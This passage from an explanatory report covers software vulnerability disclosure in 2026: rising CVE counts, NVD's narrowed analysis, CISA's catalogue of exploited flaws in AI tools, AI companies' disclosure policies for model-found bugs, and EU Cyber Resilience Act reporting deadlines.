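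NIST, which runs NVD, reported that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Applying that growth to the CVE Program's earlier yearly count of 46,959 would give about 62,000 for 2026. In February, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, forecast about 59,000 for the year, with a wide range of uncertainty. Both figures predate the summer, when rclone and PHP were receiving so many reports, so they may be too low.

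The numbers in CVE IDs don't help check this, because the CVE Program gives out IDs in blocks and CNAs reserve some that they never use or later reject. For example, PHP's October flaws are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, which doesn't mean that 109,617 other flaws came before them that year.

CVE ID numbers can be a misleading guide to how many flaws have been found. The last IDs in CERT/CC's July note on SGLang are just below 16,000, while the one it reserved for Transformers on 25 August is above 80,000. If the IDs were a count, that gap would mean about 64,000 new flaws in a matter of weeks, more than all the records of the previous year. A meaningful comparison has to count only published records and exclude rejected ones. Even that count reflects the work of finders and CNAs as much as the safety of software, because the total rises when a company starts to document its flaws properly.

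### What NVD still analyses

NVD used to try to analyse every CVE record. In April 2026 NIST announced that it would give priority to records that meet at least one of these conditions:

- CISA lists the flaw as exploited.
- The US federal government uses the affected software.
- The software counts as "critical" under a 2021 executive order, a category that includes operating systems, web browsers and security tools.

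Other records remain in NVD, but NIST does not plan to analyse them unless somebody asks and NIST agrees. It has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the CNA has supplied one.

Many AI libraries will probably fall outside these conditions. A federal agency may well use Transformers or SGLang, but NIST has to know that it does, and libraries often come bundled in other products. Some scanners rely on NVD's product data and will miss a flaw without it. Python developers are better off than most, because OSV and GitHub's database identify packages by the names developers use to install them.

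The change also makes the CNA's first version of a record more important. In the Transformers case, the version range was wrong at both ends until Hugging Face corrected it. With fewer people checking records, such an error is more likely to last, though NVD might not have caught this one anyway. Maintainers can do more about these errors by answering the CNA before publication than database staff can do afterwards.

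### AI tools in CISA's catalogue

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws sets patching deadlines for federal agencies, and it now also affects which flaws NIST gives priority. The catalogue has included AI tools since at least May 2025, when CISA added CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. CISA added Ray's browser flaw, CVE-2025-62593, in August 2026, so any claim from that spring that the major AI libraries are absent needs to be checked against the current catalogue.

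A tool's absence from the catalogue is poor evidence that it is safe. CISA requires a CVE ID, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy before it lists a flaw. An attack like the one on NEAR AI cannot lead to a listing until someone links it to a CVE ID. The disputed flaw in Ray's job interface had an ID and well-documented attacks, but for two years Anyscale offered no authentication that operators could switch on.

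These requirements can also compound delays. If a CNA takes a month to assign an ID, CISA cannot list the flaw during that month, and NVD has less reason to analyse it. The delay matters most when attackers need only days to exploit the flaw.

### What AI companies promise when their models find flaws

AI companies now find vulnerabilities on a large scale, so their disclosure policies affect many maintainers at once. OpenAI's June 2025 policy for flaws in other people's software sets no fixed disclosure deadline by default. In 2026, Anthropic adopted a 90-day default, which Google's Project Zero also uses. Anthropic has people check serious findings before it sends them to maintainers.

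An open-ended embargo suits a small team that is working on a fix. PHP, whose embargo lasted 71 days, might have struggled to meet CERT/CC's 45-day deadline. But an open-ended embargo gives a finder little leverage over a project that doesn't respond, as happened with SGLang. A fixed deadline provides that leverage, but if a company reports 50 flaws to one project on the same day, all 50 deadlines also fall on the same day. A fairer policy would take account of how many reports a maintainer already has and have finders send the most serious ones first.

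Human checking helps by moving part of the sorting from the maintainer to the finder, but it does not produce the fix. In the discussion that Stanley started and quotes, Lucas Holt asked finders who intend to go public to at least use their AI to include a possible patch. Stanley agreed but still worried about handling so many reports in private. CERT/CC's unused patch for SGLang shows that a patch helps only if a maintainer looks at it.

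Money is another complaint. AI companies have paid for some of the searching, and PHP benefited from an Anthropic model and an OpenAI programme. But Whittaker notes that large technology companies do not pay their share for the software they use, and that reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. Models have made flaws cheap to find, but repairing code that nearly every request passes through still requires the few people who understand it. The foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the October flaws full time.

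A central clearinghouse, such as Gold Eagle in the United States, could reduce the duplication. If Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had all reported to one place, someone could have matched their findings before PHP's developers had to. But a clearinghouse would work only if both finders and maintainers used it, and a volunteer who ignores CERT/CC may ignore another government-backed body. It would also hold details of many unpatched vulnerabilities in one system, so a single leak could do far more harm than the one in October.

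### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU has chosen to put legal duties on manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Each report has three stages:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
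| 72 hours after learning of it | General information about the flaw, the attack and any measures taken |
| 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | A final report, including the severity and the remedy |

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

Dozens of security experts objected to the draft law in a 2023 open letter. They warned that governments would acquire a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies could steal or agencies could use for surveillance. The final law lets a national team delay passing a report to other countries in exceptional cases, but the early warning is still due within a day. PHP's experience with a much smaller group of trusted companies is a reason to take the concern about leaks seriously.

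The duty does not apply to unexploited flaws, which are far more numerous, so many more AI-found reports will not by themselves lead to many more notifications. Volunteers who publish code without selling it are not manufacturers under the Act, and organisations that support open-source projects have lighter obligations. But a company that builds SGLang into a product and sells it in the EU has to report an exploited flaw in that product within 24 hours, even if the flaw is in SGLang's code and SGLang's maintainers have not responded to anyone.
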